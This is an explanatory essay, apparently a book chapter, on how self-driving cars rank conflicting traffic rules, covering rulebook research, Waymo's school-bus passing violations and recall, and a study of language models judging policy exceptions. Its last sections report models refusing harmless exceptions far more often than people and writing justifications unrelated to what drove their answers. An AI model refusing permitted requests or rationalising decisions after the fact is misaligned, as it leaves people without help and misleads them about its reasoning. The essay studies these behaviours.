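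If not crossing the solid line ranks above progress, the car waits, because waiting scores 0 for the line, lower than the wide pass's 2.0. It could explain, "I'm waiting because I would have to cross a solid line to pass the van." If progress ranks higher, the car makes the wide pass, because passing delays it by 8 seconds and waiting by 180. It could then explain, "I crossed the line because the lane was blocked and the oncoming lane was clear." If the passenger asks why it went so far over the line, the car could say it was leaving room for the cyclist.

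These are contrastive explanations, and each comes from the highest-ranked rule on which two trajectories differ. The part about the oncoming lane relies instead on a counterfactual, which shows that the clear lane was one of the causes of the crossing. If a vehicle had been coming the other way, both passes would have had a collision score above 0, and the car would have waited under either ranking.

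In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) proves that if the best trajectory is riskier than an alternative under one rule, it must be less risky under another rule that does not rank lower. The car can therefore always cite such a rule to justify its choice.

As with the derivations from Dutch law, such an explanation is faithful only if the planner actually used the ranking to choose. Unlike those derivations, it does not show that the crossing was legal.

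### Where a strict ranking goes wrong

A strict ranking lets a trivial breach of a higher rule outweigh any breach of a lower one, so changes to the example can lead to decisions that few drivers would defend. If the line ranks above progress, the car would wait 180 hours as readily as 180 seconds. If progress ranks above the line and the van's driver is getting back in and will leave in 10 seconds, the car would cross the line to save 2 seconds. And if the wide pass left 1.49 metres instead of 1.5, its clearance score would be 0.01, which is enough to keep the car waiting behind the van indefinitely.

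Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, found a related problem when they compared a rulebook's choices with people's. In one scene, several pedestrians come close to the car. The rulebook ranked keeping a distance above driving predictably, so it favoured sudden manoeuvres such as a lane change. Most people wanted the car to stay on course, which the team attributes to the pedestrians, not the car, having closed the distance.

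Wongpiromsarn's answer to trivial breaches is to give each rule $r$ a tolerance $\gamma_r$ and count only what exceeds it:

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho_r(\tau) - \gamma_r,\, 0\}.$$

Here $\rho_r(\tau)$ is the risk of trajectory $\tau$ under the rule, for example its average or worst-case score. The original rulebooks compare outcomes that are already known, but a planner has to choose a trajectory before other people act. With a clearance tolerance of 5 centimetres, the one-centimetre shortfall counts as 0 and the car can pass the van.

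In Wongpiromsarn's own example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. If it slows gently, some pedestrians would take this as an invitation to cross. With the example's illustrative probabilities, slowing gently has an expected collision score of 1.75, compared with 0.225 for keeping the same speed. If the car accepts almost no risk of a collision, it must either brake hard to a stop or move 1 metre out of its lane. It brakes if the tolerance for leaving the lane is below 1 metre and moves over otherwise. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a complete explanation would have to mention the tolerance.

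Tolerances reduce the problem but don't remove it. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, a shortfall of 6 centimetres scores 0.01, which still outweighs any delay.

### How long to wait

An engineer could also add a tolerance so that the car doesn't cross the line just to save 2 seconds. Suppose the first 60 seconds of delay do not count. If the van will leave in 10 seconds, waiting and passing both score 0 for progress, so the car waits to avoid crossing the line. If the van will stay for 180 seconds, waiting scores 120 and passing still scores 0, so the car passes.

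A 60-second waiting limit puts a number on the nervousness Morignot and Nashashibi describe, but it is another fixed rule that needs its own exceptions. Waiting 60 seconds behind an abandoned lorry is pointless. A car that counts only the time it has already waited may also pull out just as the van's driver starts the engine. Predicting the remaining delay would work better, but the car would then have to judge how long the van will stay from clues such as an open rear door.

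The objection is fair, but any car that sometimes waits and sometimes goes has such a limit, even if it is only implicit in a trained network. When the limit is written down, the car can report it to a passenger, and a regulator can ask for a different one.

Many planners also look only a few seconds ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how such a planner can obey a rule until breaking it becomes unavoidable. The paper ranks three traffic rules in a rulebook and proposes planning that anticipates these conflicts. A three-second plan cannot account for a three-minute delay, so another part of the system has to track the wait.

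### Rankings as weights

Planners usually minimise a total penalty, which makes a strict ranking awkward to use. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) turn the ranking into weights. Their planner mainly checks whether a trajectory passes or fails each rule. With $N$ rules, passing the rule in position $i$ earns $a^{N-i+1}$ points, where $a$ is slightly more than 2. For three rules and $a = 2.01$, the rewards are about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0, so the top rule outweighs the other two together. The planner produced 7 to 10 plans a second in simulation. But the ranking is still strict, and the size of a breach only breaks ties between trajectories that pass the same rules.

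Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, give up strictness on purpose. They work mainly at TORC Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck. Their planner sorts rules into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. It adds a penalty of

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} \rho_j \sum_k \big(s_k^{(j)}\big)^2,$$

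where $s_k^{(j)}$ is the allowance for breaches in tier $j$ at time step $k$, which has to cover the largest one. The weights $\rho_j$ fall steeply from safety to efficiency, but a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a breach in a higher one. Squaring makes small breaches cheap. A clearance shortfall of 1 centimetre costs 8,100 times less than one of 90 centimetres, so it would no longer hold up the car for hours. The drawback, which the team acknowledges, is that the planner also tolerates small breaches of safety rules.

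The team tested the planner in simulation on 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. It replanned ten times a second, and a typical plan took 28 milliseconds to compute. Its average compliance across 16 safety and traffic rules was 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. The gap was larger for some rules, including the speed limit (2.3 points) and staying on the drivable surface (2.1 points). None of the nine kinds of rule built into the planner concerns lane markings, so these results provide little evidence of how it would handle passing a stopped van.

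Weights also complicate explanations. The planner logs how far it relaxed each rule, so an engineer could see that the car had broken the speed limit and by how much. But a strict ranking lets the car name the one rule that decided between two trajectories, whereas a weighted total may reflect several small penalties that decided the matter together.

### Who sets the order

In the worked example, swapping the priority of two rules was enough to make the car cross the line. Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability, following public debate. They would leave the remaining choices, which could be numerous, to manufacturers. At the time, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and the team estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

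One of the team's tests shows why liability is a sensitive matter. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two oncoming vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, and it cannot stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this gives it more distance to brake. If the rulebook ranks collisions that are the car's fault as worse, it stays in its lane and collides at a higher speed with the vehicle on the wrong side of the road. A company might prefer that ranking to limit its liability, but the people in the vehicles probably would not.

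Aptiv, nuTonomy's parent company, has publicly argued that self-driving cars must break some rules for the sake of safety. Its example, similar to the van, is a double-parked truck that makes a car detour across solid lane markings. But a car waiting behind a parked truck is not usually in much danger, so the company would mostly be ranking traffic flow above obeying the marking.

Where people disagree about which of two rules matters more, a regulator could leave them incomparable, with neither ranked above the other. If the solid line and progress are incomparable in the worked example, the rulebook still rules out the close pass but allows either waiting or the wide pass. The regulator avoids claiming an agreement that does not exist, but the car still has to choose. Censi and colleagues expect developers to add priorities until the order is complete. A faithful explanation would then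 be that the shared rules allowed either choice and the manufacturer preferred that the car keep moving.

### Learning the order from people

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, checked a rulebook against public opinion. They showed 65 people with driving experience in North America pairs of simulated drives through the same scene and asked which was more reasonable. Experts had written the 14 rules without seeing the answers. The rulebook could not rank 118 of the 1,682 pairs, mostly because it did not specify whether clearance on the left or on the right mattered more. On the rest, it agreed with the crowd's overall preference 78.9% of the time, nearly as often as the median participant (84.1%).

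Chang and colleagues used the same judgements to test a rulebook that ranks groups of similar rules, and its results matched the crowd's on 80.9% of pairs. They then used an algorithm to reorder the groups for each scene, keeping the most safety-critical rules at the top, which raised agreement to about 86%. However, they appear to have tuned and scored these rankings on the same judgements, so the improvement may be smaller in new scenes. A car would also have to work out which ranking suits the scene, which is much the same problem as recognising an exception.

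These studies do not show whether people would rather wait behind the van or cross the line. The simulated scenes included no bicycles, and neither rulebook scored progress in the comparisons. Chang and colleagues place progress near the bottom of their default ranking, so a car using that ranking would presumably wait behind the van. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports experts' views on a closer case, in which a car can overtake a cyclist only by crossing a double yellow line. Several experts thought the car should cross, partly to keep a safe distance from the cyclist and to keep traffic moving. They knew this might be illegal but accepted it if the result was better for everyone on the road.

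Even when people agree on the order of the rules, the explanation depends on how engineers define each one. Chang and colleagues changed their test for whether another vehicle is in front of the car or beside it, basing it on the direction the car is facing instead of its future path. This changed the preferred trajectory in only 23 comparisons but changed the deciding rule in 251. In at least 228 of those, the preferred trajectory stayed the same but the reason for it changed.

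## Robotaxis at stopped school buses and dark traffic lights

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo said this happened because its software had mistakenly ranked keeping out of a bus's way above staying stopped for it. Cars kept passing stopped buses after Waymo corrected the ranking, and in one case a remote assistant had given the car a wrong answer.

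All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the left side of the bus. Drivers must stay stopped until the signals end, rather than stopping and then going as they would at an ordinary stop sign.

### The Atlanta bus

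The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes the incident, which took place on 22 September. The car came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus and halted. It then steered round the front of the bus and drove the length of its left side, passing close to students who were getting off and then passing the stop arm.

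ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports Waymo's reply that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach, and that the car drove slowly and kept a safe distance from the children. That could explain why the car set off, but it explains less well why the car went on past the stop arm itself. The children getting off the bus would also have given a human driver a good clue.

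Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA thought there had very likely been other similar incidents.

### Nineteen violations in Austin

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a 20 November letter from the city's school district to Waymo, counts 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove on moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

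Four days after the school district asked Waymo to stand down, Topka (2025) asked the company in an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, according to Phil Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use for standing down when there is proof that its "computer driver" keeps breaking a traffic law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

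Human drivers in Austin illegally pass school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, so Waymo accounts for a small share of the violations. *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, in School Transportation News, reports that the figure used to be 10,000 to 12,000, and that the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, cites a fall in repeat offenders. Most people presumably learn from a ticket. Waymo's cars in Austin run the same automated driving system, so it is fair to treat them as one driver with 19 violations in a school term by late November.

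### Waymo's explanation

On 10 December 2025 Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. Sometimes, while a car was waiting for a school bus, its system determined that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

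In the notation used for Dutch traffic law, the conflict looks like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_{\text{stay}} &: \text{school bus signals on} \Rightarrow [O]\,\text{stay stopped} \\
r_{\text{clear}} &: \text{impeding a priority vehicle} \Rightarrow [O]\,\text{move on}
\end{aligned}
$$

Waymo's software probably does not store its rules in this form, but it behaved as if $r_{\text{clear}} > r_{\text{stay}}$. The remedy reverses the order.

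There was a second, underlying mistake. A waiting car can hardly impede a bus that has stopped to load children, because the bus is not trying to go anywhere. Waymo wrote that the feature had caused no such trouble until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system began to classify the car as being in the way. The form describes the remedy as a change of priority, along with unspecified "other enhancements" around school buses, but does not mention correcting the prediction. With the ranking reversed, this error should no longer make the car move, but the system may still make it.

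This is an explanation in the strict sense, and there is decent evidence for it, because the same feature was harmless under the old predictions and caused violations under the new ones. But the account comes from Waymo and may not cover every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Some of the others may not have led to a citation that Waymo knew of, and some may have had a different cause. Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), and this fault cannot explain any that came before the August release.

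Waymo dates the first case to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident, but describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, whereas NHTSA describes one that stopped. They may be describing two different events.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo installed the new software on its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". Waymo stated in the recall report that the fault had caused no collisions.

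The school districts' counts kept rising:

| Count as of | Austin, since August 2025 | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | No figure |
| 5 December 2025 | 20 | 6 |
| January 2026 | 24 | 9 |

The first Austin figure comes from the district's letter, and the December figures come from CBS News. The January figure for Atlanta comes from Education Week, and the January figure for Austin comes from *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* on Particle.news, a news aggregator.

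Five of the first 19 violations came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. That is weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not get it until 17 November. The later cases are harder to excuse. On 1 December a car passed a stopped bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Particle.news describes videos from 11, 12 and 19 December, including one of a car that slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed. Two more violations followed on 12 and 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another on 25 March.

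Waymo and a school district had also tried to find the problem together. A school transport official describes a four-hour test in a car park, with two Waymo cars and seven buses from different makers, in a document on the Oregon Legislature's website. Two or three more violations followed. A car park test can check whether a car recognizes different buses, but it is poorly suited to reproducing a fault that depends on what the system predicts about surrounding traffic.

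In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents "most" represents. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

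Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging if true, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Nobody can check the comparison with human drivers without knowing how often Waymo's cars encounter a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked the company for that number, for every vehicle, in December 2025. A low rate of violations per encounter would support Peña's claim about the fleet as a whole, but it would not explain why a particular car drove on.

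### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

Only one of the violations after the fix has a detailed public account, from the NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash and is now investigating the Austin incidents. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus that stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather. The bus stood in the right-hand westbound lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.

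An empty Waymo car was coming the other way, in the left of the two eastbound through lanes. Texas law lets oncoming traffic continue only where something such as a barrier separates the two sides of the road. This road had only a turning lane between them, so the car had to stop, and it was the first vehicle to do so.

Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane to its right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

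The answer was wrong, and the NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave it. The question was not ideal because it covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" does not show which of these the assistant got wrong. The assistant may have inferred from the passing traffic that the signals were off, or the picture may have been poor, but these are guesses.

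Waymo has said that its system may reject an assistant's advice, so it matters how sure the car already was. Suppose the system put the probability of a school bus with active signals at $p$, and assistants get such questions wrong a fraction $e$ of the time. After a "No", the probability should be

$$\frac{p\,e}{p\,e + (1-p)(1-e)}.$$

The NTSB has not published how often assistants are wrong or how sure the car was. If assistants are wrong 2% of the time and the car was undecided, with $p = 0.5$, there is a 2% chance that the signals were on despite the assistant's answer. If the car was already 95% sure they were on, the chance is 28%, and driving on would be reckless. Even 2% is arguably too high, because driving on by mistake could have killed a child, while waiting would have delayed an empty car by a minute or so. A cautiously designed car would ask a second assistant or wait for the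 bus to move, unless its own cameras also indicated that the signals were off.

If there had been a passenger, the car could have explained that it drove on because remote assistance had reported no school bus with active signals. That explanation would probably have been faithful, but it would not have justified passing the bus.

### Where the decision went wrong

To a bystander, all these incidents look much alike, with a car slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving past it. At least four different failures could cause this behaviour, and each needs a different fix.

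The car may not recognize the bus or its signals. Waymo blamed the angle of view in Atlanta, which suggests this happened there. On 12 January the system stopped and sent a query about a school bus, so it had not missed the bus altogether. Presumably it could not identify the bus or its signals with confidence.

A car could also have the wrong rule. Hafezizadeh says that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, which would mean that their software lacks the duty to stay stopped. There is not much evidence for this explanation, though it is a very plausible one for an onlooker to give. Waymo's recall report gives a different cause for the same behaviour, and the question on 12 January makes little sense unless active signals were a reason for the car to stay. Hafezizadeh also says that some cars passed without stopping at all, which the ranking fault does not obviously explain.

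The best-supported explanation for the autumn 2025 incidents is that the system had the rule but wrongly gave something else priority over it. This is an unusual failure because the car made an exception where none was due, while most work on exceptions tries to help cars that follow rules too rigidly. Engineers who give a car reasons to break a rule also have to stop those reasons from applying when they shouldn't.

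The evidence suggests that the car left on 12 January because the assistant gave it the wrong answer. The car waited, received a "No" and then left. Waymo could test this by replaying the scene with "Yes" as the answer. If the car stays, the assistant's reply caused it to leave. If it leaves anyway, the old ranking fault or something like it is still there.

No public evidence shows which of these causes explains the other violations after the fix, but NHTSA has asked Waymo for material that could. The agency's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, required Waymo to supply video of each incident alongside the car's planned paths and the movements it predicted for other road users. It also required video of any remote assistance, the criteria by which the system or an assistant decides that a car may proceed, and "a brief explanation" of the decision-making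 behind each potential violation. If the video did not make the behaviour clear, Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. Failing to respond could cost the company up to $27,874 a day.

### Dark signals in San Francisco

In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem. On 20 December 2025 a fire cut power to much of the city, the traffic lights went dark, and robotaxis stopped at junctions and stayed there. They blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and Waymo had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026). Head Topics is an aggregator, and the same article garbles the events of 12 January, so its figures may be unreliable.

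Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as California requires of human drivers. They stop, give way to whoever arrived first, then go. By the company's count, its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote assistance before going. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and some cars waited a long time for an answer.

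A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. If each of the 70 or so assistants Waymo has on duty takes half a minute to answer, together they can handle 140 requests a minute. Suppose a power cut produces 200 a minute. The backlog then grows by 60 a minute, and after five minutes there are 300 requests in the queue. A car that asks at that point waits

$$\frac{300}{140} \approx 2.1 \text{ minutes}$$

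at a junction where a human driver would wait a few seconds. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are stuck that few are left to ask. The 30 seconds and the 200 requests are invented. Outsiders cannot work out how much spare capacity Waymo has without knowing how often its cars ask for help.

Remote assistance is economical because cars normally need help at different times. During a power cut, many cars need help with the same question at once. Waymo said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. That seems right, because one report of a power cut can replace hundreds of separate confirmations. The same approach wouldn't work for school buses, because each car has to detect whether a particular bus has its signals on at that moment.

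The two cases also suggest different design changes. In San Francisco, the car would have done better if it had asked less often. On East Oltorf Street, asking was reasonable, but the car should have been slower to accept the answer. How long a car should wait to be certain depends on what happens if it is wrong, and a long wait that protects children at a school bus can block an ambulance at a dark junction.

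### Closed roadworks

Waymo had another ranking problem on freeways. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter of 17 June, acknowledges a recall of 3,871 vehicles. Waymo describes the events that led to it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where work was under way.

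Waymo attributes the incidents to its system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone. A car that doesn't recognize the zone needs better perception, while one that recognizes it but drives in to avoid another hazard needs a different ranking of priorities. The school bus report identified a mechanism and the software release that triggered it, but this report doesn't specify which failure affected which car.

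The remedy covers both. It improves recognition, gives construction zones more weight against other hazards, and makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. The last change is the most interesting because it does not require certainty. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

### A notice addressed to the company

Austin could fine Waymo because the city's school district issues tickets based on footage from cameras on its buses. Waymo had paid about $7,200 by January, according to Particle.news, which matches 24 tickets at the $300 each reported by Bot Mutiny. Police officers have a harder time ticketing a driverless car they stop for a moving violation, because traffic codes are generally written for ticketing drivers.

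Under California rules in force since July 2026, a notice of noncompliance goes to the manufacturer, which can include a company such as Waymo that fits its own driving system to another firm's cars. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, the state agency that grants its permits, and must supply any video and driving data the DMV requests.

The notice gives the regulator a record of violations that caused no crash and might otherwise go unreported. It does not itself impose a fine, and the company does not owe the officer an explanation. Officers in California now make complaints about driverless cars through these notices, so a lack of citations is a less useful measure of a fleet's behaviour.

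If the events of 12 January had happened in California, the speed and braking data would have shown a car stopping for a school bus and then driving on. A car with the autumn ranking fault would have produced much the same data. To tell the two cases apart, the DMV would also have to ask for the car's exchange with the assistant in Michigan.

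## How trained models handle exceptions

Waymo dealt with its school-bus fault by reversing the order of two priorities. Engineers can make that kind of repair only if the software contains priorities they can find and change. An end-to-end model has to learn both a rule and its exceptions from the same records of people driving. Exceptions are rare in those records, and the drivers' reasons are not included.

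### Why ignoring exceptions costs so little

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 clips of cars arriving at a red light. In 99,980 of them, the driver stops and waits. In the other 20, a police officer waves the driver through. (These numbers are invented, and the true proportion will vary with the exception and the city.) A model that always stops gets 99.98% of the clips right. A second model obeys all 20 officers but wrongly sets off in 0.05% of the ordinary clips, or about 50 of them. The first model has higher average accuracy, even though it will never obey an officer.

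The same thing happens when training compares trajectories. Say the model's planned path is 0.5 metres from the driver's, on average, in the ordinary clips. In the clips with an officer it is 20 metres off, because the model stays put while the driver crosses the junction. The average error is

$$0.9998 \times 0.5 + 0.0002 \times 20 \approx 0.504 \text{ metres}.$$

If the model learned to handle the officers as well as everything else, its average error would fall to 0.5 metres. Making its ordinary paths 4 millimetres more accurate would reduce the average by the same amount.

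Engineers can square each distance before averaging, so that the 20 clips account for almost a quarter of the total error. But squaring gives the same weight to any other large departure from normal driving. If the records also included 60 drivers who ran the light out of impatience, training would push the model three times as hard towards copying them as towards copying the drivers in the 20 clips.

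Developers could also show the model the 20 clips more often. Repeating each one 100 times would raise their share of the training to about 2%. But the clips would still show only 20 officers, so the model might learn to set off whenever a bright jacket appears. Someone would also have to find the clips first.

### What the records leave out

When an officer waves a driver through a red light, the recorded clip contains images, speeds and steering angles. If the officer was outside the camera's view, the clip looks like an offence. Even when the officer is visible, nothing in the data marks the wave as the reason for going, so the model may learn to respond to something else that tends to accompany these cases, such as another car moving off just ahead.

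Written annotations of driving videos typically describe or rationalise the driver's actions after the fact, as Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-Drive*. A model trained on them may learn to write sensible reasons while its decisions depend on something else. The explanations of the Berkeley dashcam videos have the same weakness.

The question annotators are asked also matters, as Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, rules about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the team collected 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 online workers judged every item in each of two ways.

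One group said only whether each feature was present, for instance whether a dog was large. The team then applied the rule, counting any prohibited feature as a violation. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. This second group found fewer violations, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothes and comments. Telling the first group what the judgements were for did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm somebody.

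The team then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels. In all four settings, those trained on factual labels wrongly reported violations more often than the others. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

None of these settings involved driving, but a company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it trains a program to check its cars' conduct by having workers mark every clip in which a car touches a solid line, then labeling each of those clips a violation. The program would probably be harsher than people who judged for themselves whether each clip showed a violation. Engineers who used its verdicts as a penalty in training would pass that harshness on to the car.

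These codes had no exceptions, so the leniency was mostly about borderline facts, as with Hart's roller skates. Cases like Fuller's war memorial, where the rule clearly applies, need a different test.

### Ten policies and 303 people

Three researchers at Harvard Business School, Johns Hopkins and MIT have tested language models on requests that clearly break a rule but may deserve an exception. They published their first results in 2025 and a revised version, with more models, in April 2026. Each of their ten scenarios states a simple policy and describes a request that breaks it. In one, you are buying flour for a friend's birthday cake, and the friend has told you not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs more. In others, a loan officer considers an applicant whose credit score is below the minimum of 580, a professor receives an essay after a noon deadline, and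 an airline customer with an unchangeable ticket wants to fly home early to say goodbye to their father.

Each scenario has six levels of severity. For example, the flour's price ranges from $25 down to $10.01, and the father may be heading for a holiday or a hospice. In December 2024, 303 people in the United States answered all ten scenarios, each at a randomly chosen level, and explained their answers, so about 50 people answered each version. Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta answered the same questions repeatedly, and GPT-4o answered each version 1,000 times.

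The researchers counted how often people and models refused to make an exception. Write $R_{ij}$ for the refusal rate in scenario $i$ at level $j$. The average gap between a model and people over $N$ versions is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\left|R^{\text{model}}_{ij} - R^{\text{people}}_{ij}\right|.$$

If 20% of people refuse and a model always refuses, the gap for that version is 80 percentage points.

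The models were much stricter than people. GPT-4o would not buy the flour even at one cent over the limit. The first round of tests included OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, but they were also too strict.

The human figures are rough. In a scenario about university admissions with a minimum test score of 1000, people rejected a student with 690 more often than a student with 490, which is hard to explain except by chance. The researchers had meant the levels to run from the least to the most acceptable exception, but they reordered them afterwards to match the answers. The reordering makes the human answers look more orderly than they were, but it does not affect the gaps between people and models, because each gap compares them on the same version.

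### A red light and a person who has fainted

One of the ten scenarios is about driving. You are waiting at a red light that may take a few minutes to change, there are no other cars on the road, and somebody on the pavement ahead needs help. In the mildest version the person has shivered, and in others the person has stumbled or collapsed. When the person had fainted, 83.3% of people said they would run the light. About 50 people answered, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, but it would still be a large majority. A model that always waited would differ from these people by 83.3 points.

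The scenario removes much of what makes this hard for a car. The text includes the facts that the person has fainted and the road is empty, which a car would have to work out from its sensors. People were also saying what they would do, which may differ from what they do at a real light.

The scenario also leaves out the law. Under the Dutch principle of necessity, a court would ask whether the driver had to run the light or could have called an ambulance or gone on foot. A robotaxi with nobody inside can't give first aid, so it might do more good by staying put and alerting the emergency services. The 83.3% figure is good evidence that people treat a red light as a rule with exceptions, but it doesn't show that a driverless car should copy them here.

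### Justifying the same answer three ways

The researchers first tried to make the models more flexible by changing the instructions. They told GPT-4o to decide by weighing consequences, by following moral duties, or by considering what a virtuous person would do, but it remained strict. It refused to buy flour at $10.01 when told to weigh consequences, because the friend might be upset about the extra cent, and when told to follow duties, because the friend's instruction created one.

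The reasoning in the first answer is strained, since a friend with no birthday cake would presumably be more upset. GPT-4o seems to have produced a justification to fit an answer that the instruction did not change. If a car gave reasons in this way, a passenger who asked for the ethical thinking behind a decision could get a respectable answer unrelated to what caused the decision.

Telling the model to reason step by step, by analysing the exception and applying the policy before concluding, helped only slightly.

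### Training on answers and on explanations

The third approach was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. Here the examples were the human answers. In one version the model learned from "yes" or "no" alone, and in the other from the same word followed by the person's explanation, at an average of 18 words in total. This table gives the average gap from people's refusal rates, in percentage points:

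| Model | No extra training | Trained on yes/no answers | Trained on answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 |

After training on explanations, GPT-4o nearly always bought the flour at $10.01, with comments such as "It's only a penny more." The researchers concluded from these results that a model has to learn how people decide as well as what they decide.

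The Gemini results weaken that conclusion. Both kinds of training helped Gemini, but plain yes/no answers helped it more. The Gemini comparison is also cleaner, because both versions used all ten scenarios and all 303 responses per scenario. OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets, so the researchers could train GPT-4o on yes/no answers for only four scenarios and on explanations for those four plus one more. They also trained GPT-4o on 303 yes/no answers per scenario but only 50 explanations.

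It isn't clear why the two models differ. One possibility is that an 18-word example has one word for the decision and 17 for the reason, so a model can learn to sound more like people without deciding more like them. After training, the models' explanations became almost indistinguishable from human ones on a standard measure of text similarity. That makes the explanations plausible, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model made its decision. There is some reason to doubt that they are, because the model writes "yes" or "no" before it writes the reason.

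OpenAI rejected the training set for the red-light scenario, perhaps because it involves physical danger, but did not say why it rejected particular sets. A developer teaching a car's model about exceptions would need many examples of people breaking traffic rules, and the same filter might reject them.

### Problems with the measure

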